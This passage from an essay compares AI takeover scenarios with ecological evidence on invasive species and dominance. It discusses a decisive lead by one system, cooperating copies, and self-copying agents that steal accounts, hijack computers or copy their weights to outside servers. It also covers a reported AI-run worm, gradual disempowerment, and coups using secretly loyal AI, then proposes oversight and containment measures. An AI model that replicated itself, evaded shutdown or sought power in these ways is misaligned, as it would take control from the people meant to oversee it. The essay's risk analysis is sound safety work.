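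Rainey places today's language models on the first route. On the second, he expects conflicts like those between other partner species, which would require policing, sanctions or a choice of partners. He calls the third an autogenic transition, in which something a lineage made for itself becomes part of what it passes on.

He also suggests that businesses could become such units. A company can't normally produce offspring that closely resemble it. But if an AI system held its routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, somebody could copy that system to a new site, where it would recruit people and run a similar company. Competition would then favour the combinations that copied themselves most reliably, and people might keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's routines.

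The family version looks far off. People switch between models, parents rarely pass one on to their children, and a single model serves millions of unrelated users, so nothing yet ties a family's success to that of one AI lineage. Human generations are also so long that AI systems would change radically between parent and child. The business version seems more plausible because companies can copy software and open new branches within months.

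Rainey is less reassuring than Hochberg about who would be in charge. One of the two microbes in the ancient merger gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI wouldn't prevent this, because selection acts on the whole unit regardless of which part came first. Mitochondria are safe, since the cell can't live without them, and many human cells contain hundreds, but they can no longer live or reproduce on their own.

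## What does this change in scenarios of AI takeover?

People could lose control to AI in several ways, and each depends on a different mix of traits. The table shows how strong the ecological evidence is for each trait and how AI systems in late 2026 compare.

| Trait | Evidence that it helps a species | Do AI systems have it? | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Strong for surviving the early stages, none for control | Yes: thousands of copies of a model can run at once | Companies that own the chips |
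| Reproduction rate | Mixed: a modest help to mammals, reptiles and amphibians, but not to birds | Yes, far beyond any animal | Companies and users, though agents can start other agents |
| Introduction effort | Strong: the most reliable predictor of establishment | Yes: companies release models to millions of users | Developers and customers |
| Adaptability | Moderate: tolerant plants tend to be widespread | Partly: broad skills but narrow physical needs | Developers for skills, power and chip companies for physical needs |
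| Intelligence | Modest for survival in new places, a single case for control | Yes in many fields, but less proven in physical work | Developers, and anyone who modifies a public model |
| Cooperation | Strong for abundance in ants, weak for control | Partly: teams often do worse than one coordinator | Mostly the people who set up the teams |
| Cumulative culture | Strong, but from humans alone | Mostly inherited from people | Developers, who choose what the next model learns |
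| Niche construction | Strong for impact, mainly humans for control | Very little of their own | Companies, utilities and voters |

AI systems already have most of these traits to some degree, but people still control nearly all of them. A takeover scenario has to explain how that control would pass to AI systems, or to a few people who command them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. It also distinguishes harm by a single agent from harm that arises from interactions among many agents and can't be traced to any one of them. Five scenarios that writers on AI risk often discuss differ in how suddenly people lose control and in whether one agent or many cause the harm.

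### One system far ahead of all others

In the oldest of the five scenarios, one AI system becomes so much more capable than people and other AI systems that nobody can stop it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how such a system could come to act against people. It might pursue a badly chosen objective to an extreme, or its goals might drift as its circumstances changed. It might also seek power as a means to its goals while appearing to be under control.

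The ecological evidence gives little support to scenarios in which a single AI system takes over mostly through intelligence. No single animal has ever controlled other species, however clever it was, and humans did so only after many generations of shared learning. But an AI system can start with much of what those generations wrote down and run as thousands of copies, so it would be in a much better position than a lone human.

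The evidence does support the part of the scenario in which the best AI system displaces its rivals. Under Chesson's condition, if two AI lineages had a niche overlap of 0.95, an advantage of just over 5% would be enough for one to exclude the other, but the weaker system's owners could still keep it running at a loss. Displacing people would take a far larger advantage. The system would also depend on people for electricity and chips, although Lo and Zhao's model suggests that this dependence protects people less as AI systems learn to repair themselves.

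The most useful thing to watch is how quickly rivals catch up. The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that other companies will soon match Anthropic's Mythos model, because AI abilities have tended to spread rapidly. If that continues, people will have comparable systems to help them resist a dangerous one. But measuring the lead in months could be misleading. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Concern should rise and fall with the gap in ability between the best system and the next best.

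### Many copies working together

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of a "country of geniuses in a data center". He compares the brainpower of one AI cluster to that of 50 million Nobel Prize winners and considers it a grave threat to national security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In this scenario, the danger comes as much from the number of copies and how well they cooperate as from the ability of each one. Similarly, the 2021 article *Robot Evolution* argues that robots that evolve could do serious harm with only the intelligence of animals, by working together in large numbers as ants and wasps do.

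*Ecology of AI Agents* describes several ways a population of agents could grow without permission. Agents could run more agents on stolen accounts, take over other people's computers, or copy their own weights to outside servers. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency. Agents could also recruit AI systems that are already running, which Crawley and Tanaka say happened in the 2026 incident at OpenAI. Some ants similarly raid other nests for young that later work for the raiders.

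Ant supercolonies crowd out other species without managing them, so they are poor evidence that a large population of AI agents would gain control. A population threshold like the one in Crawley and Tanaka's model could still make a large group much harder to contain than a small one. However, today's teams of AI agents perform well below their potential.

AI takeover would be a greater concern if large groups of agents began to organise themselves well without being told to, for example by appointing a leader and checking one another's work. Concern should fall if agents reliably reported each other's misconduct to people, because thousands of agents could then hardly keep a plan secret. However, copies of one model may all make the same choice about reporting, so either very many agents might report a plan or none might.

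### Copies that nobody controls

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) considers two ways AI systems could start reproducing outside human control. Somebody could release them deliberately, or an agent could begin copying itself on its own initiative. Either would create what Müller and colleagues call an ecosystem scenario. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that the usual safety measures would then stop working, because a developer can't monitor or shut down copies that run on other people's machines.

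Researchers have already built a prototype computer worm (a program that spreads from one machine to another) that runs its own AI model on the computers it infects, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The model works out a separate attack for each new target.

In this scenario, AI systems need to reproduce fast and be able to survive in many places, but they don't need to be more intelligent than people. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on when machines will reach human-level intelligence.

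The ecological evidence supports the idea that such a population could survive. Rats and mice have outlasted thousands of years of traps and poison. The computer worm Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers and was still on hundreds of thousands of them years later, although Microsoft had released a fix before it began to spread. But neither rodents nor Conficker gained control over people, and self-copying AI systems would need more than the ability to persist to do so.

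A worm dies out if each copy leads to fewer than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If each copy would otherwise lead to three others, people have to protect more than two-thirds of the machines the worm could reach. If each would lead to 20, they have to protect more than 95%. One fix can protect millions of machines against an ordinary worm, but it would protect far fewer against a worm that looks for a different weakness in each one.

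Some agents would be easier to stop. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that consist of a few text files and use a model that may run elsewhere. They can reproduce by copying the files, which is much easier than stealing a model's weights. The post compares them to computer viruses and doesn't consider them a likely existential threat. A company running their model could cut them off once it recognised them, but nobody could do that to agents running their own copy of a public model.

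The most important thing to observe is how long an unwanted population of AI systems lasts once people try to remove it. Eliminating one within weeks would suggest that defenders can control such populations. If one survived for months and later copies became steadily harder to detect, selection would probably be acting on the copies.

### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, and staff the police and the army. According to figures cited in the paper, labour has received about 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI systems did most of this work, companies and states would have less reason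 to look after people. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result, since they tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need.

In the milder form of this scenario, people become richer but lose influence. Suppose people start with all the income, and the economy grows tenfold while their total income doubles. They would then have a fifth of all income, and most of the economy would serve other purposes. In the more severe form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford what they need to live.

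Of the five scenarios, this one most resembles ordinary competition between species. It relies on introduction effort and broad skills, and AI systems have a lot of both because people use them almost everywhere. The loss of large mammals is also relevant because hunters eliminated many species without planning to.

The comparison with human dominance over other animals fits less well on the question of who ends up in control. A farmer decides what happens to cattle, but if AI systems ran most companies and government offices, their combined actions might produce results that no person or machine had chosen. People would then have lost control without any AI system gaining it. Cyanobacteria also changed the planet without any direction when they added oxygen to the air.

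The history of life gives some hope that people would survive an AI takeover. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, points out that bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and that some began living inside them. People might likewise keep a niche that machines have no use for. But surviving this way wouldn't restore their influence.

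People also own the resources for now, but ownership may not protect them for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios describe how one loss of influence leads to another but leave out resistance, such as protests or new laws, that could slow the process. The American votes against data centres show that such resistance can happen. Kulveit and colleagues consider attempts to resist, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is probably right that people will resist losing power, but they would have a better chance of succeeding while governments and companies still needed their work.

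Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting a loss of human influence by measuring AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws become. The results of people's attempts to overrule AI systems would be especially informative. Concern should fall if courts, voters and company boards regularly overrule them and their decisions hold. If they never try, it will be hard to tell whether the systems are making good decisions or people have stopped checking.

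### A few people with obedient machines

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, whereas at present even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. The report, published by the research group Forethought, identifies three dangers: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to abilities that would help them stage a coup. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters.

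Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and sometimes this matters enormously. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine that came under pressure from American warships during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Its captain and political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

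The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that somebody will refuse. Suppose a coup takes 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems did most of the work and the coup needed only ten people, that chance would be about 90%.

Evidence about dominance within a species is more relevant to a human coup using AI than evidence about competition between species, because both sides are human. A male chimpanzee often needs allies to gain and keep dominance. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that hunter-gatherers commonly join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them. These examples suggest that the need for allies limits how much power one individual can hold. AI systems could remove that limit if they followed orders reliably. Selecting AI systems for obedience may therefore make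 a coup easier, even if it makes their uncontrolled reproduction less likely.

Zador and LeCun's argument that machines have no drive to dominate doesn't rule out this scenario, because the people in charge could give them one. But those people might not stay in charge. A forum comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would make it very easy for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and could hardly ask other people to monitor them.

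Concern should rise as fewer people have to agree before a government or company can use its most powerful AI systems. It should fall if outside inspectors develop reliable ways to find hidden loyalties, and if the police and the army still need many people who can refuse an order.

### Where the comparison with species breaks down

AI systems differ from wild species in at least four ways that affect the risk.

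Because developers design AI systems, they can leave out dangerous abilities and withdraw a version that goes wrong. This lowers the risk only as long as developers notice problems and want to fix them. But design also removes some of the trade-offs that limit animals, so we can't rely on AI systems having a weakness to offset every strength. For example, large-brained animals tend to breed slowly, while a highly capable model can quickly be copied onto thousands of chips.

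Developers can also influence what AI systems try to achieve, for example by training them to avoid harming people, whereas nobody could teach the rats on Pacific islands to leave birds' eggs alone. If this works, it lowers the risk from a single powerful system, large populations of copies, and self-copying lineages. It would help less against the gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human institutions could stop serving people even if each AI system did what its designers intended. Training AI systems to obey a few people could make a coup easier.

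Unlike mammoths, people can foresee danger and prepare for it. They can pass laws, build defences, and perhaps bargain with AI systems, as long as they have something to offer and some way to enforce the deal. On balance this foresight lowers the risk, but it can also cause trouble. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. He compares such effects to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. A government that expected a rival to build an unbeatable AI system might attack first, or abandon its own safety rules to catch up.

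The speed of change mostly raises the risk, because laws adapt far more slowly than AI systems do. The Free Press Journal reports that Amodei compares the gap between AI and policy to the Hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a slow creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. If a law takes two years to pass and a new generation of AI arrives every six months, the law will be four generations behind when it passes. Fast change also lets developers correct a known fault quickly, but somebody has to notice the fault first, and people may lose influence gradually without any obvious fault appearing.

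### Measuring and limiting AI populations

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time or in small groups. Crawley and Tanaka propose testing larger groups step by step, and also measuring how many more agents could run on captured computers and how quickly people shut stray agents down. Developers would then keep each deployment below the estimated critical size. Crawley and Tanaka see this as an addition to Amodei's proposal to pace the growth of AI capabilities.

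One objection is that small tests may be a poor guide to large populations. In the earlier example with critical sizes of about 31 and 970 agents, groups of 16 would succeed 17% of the time in the first case and 11% in the second. A developer that ran 100 such tests would mistake one case for the other about one time in five. Tests on larger groups would be more accurate, but they would cost more and could be dangerous if the agents escaped.

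Müller and colleagues want to prevent uncontrolled growth altogether. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend "absolute and complete" centralised human control over AI reproduction. Their reason, TechRadar reports, is that AI systems that copied themselves efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

Complete control is hard to imagine when anyone can already download and copy a public model. Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, appeal to the precautionary principle, by which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This answers the objection that the danger is unproven, but people can still disagree about which measures are cost-effective. Rana and Singh suggest an "evolvability risk assessment" to decide which systems need controls. That would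 be easier to apply, though a system could pass it and become more dangerous after somebody modified the system.

### Keeping people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect these limits to be mainly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by getting around it, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't. If the state shared out the wealth, people would come to depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, but people would need a way to check that their delegates were doing so.

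Scientific American's article recommends that people keep an economic role, and it explains why with two imaginary countries run by AI. One devotes itself to its citizens' comfort, while the other puts more into resources and technology and becomes more powerful. If their economies started equal and grew by 3% and 5% a year, the second would be about 2.6 times as large after 50 years. The same competition makes the advice hard to follow, because a country that kept people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply would also grow more slowly. It would probably need other countries to agree to similar rules.

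Measures against one scenario can make another more likely. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several groups access to the most advanced AI, auditing it for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from more than one supplier. These steps would make a coup harder, but each extra group with a copy of a model would give the model another chance to escape. Central control of copying would reduce that risk but give great power to whoever controlled it.

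Separating permission to use a model from permission to copy it could ease the conflict. Several independent groups could use the same model on closely guarded servers, and nobody could install it anywhere else unless more than one group agreed. The server operators would still have a lot of power, so the other groups would need inspectors the operators couldn't dismiss.
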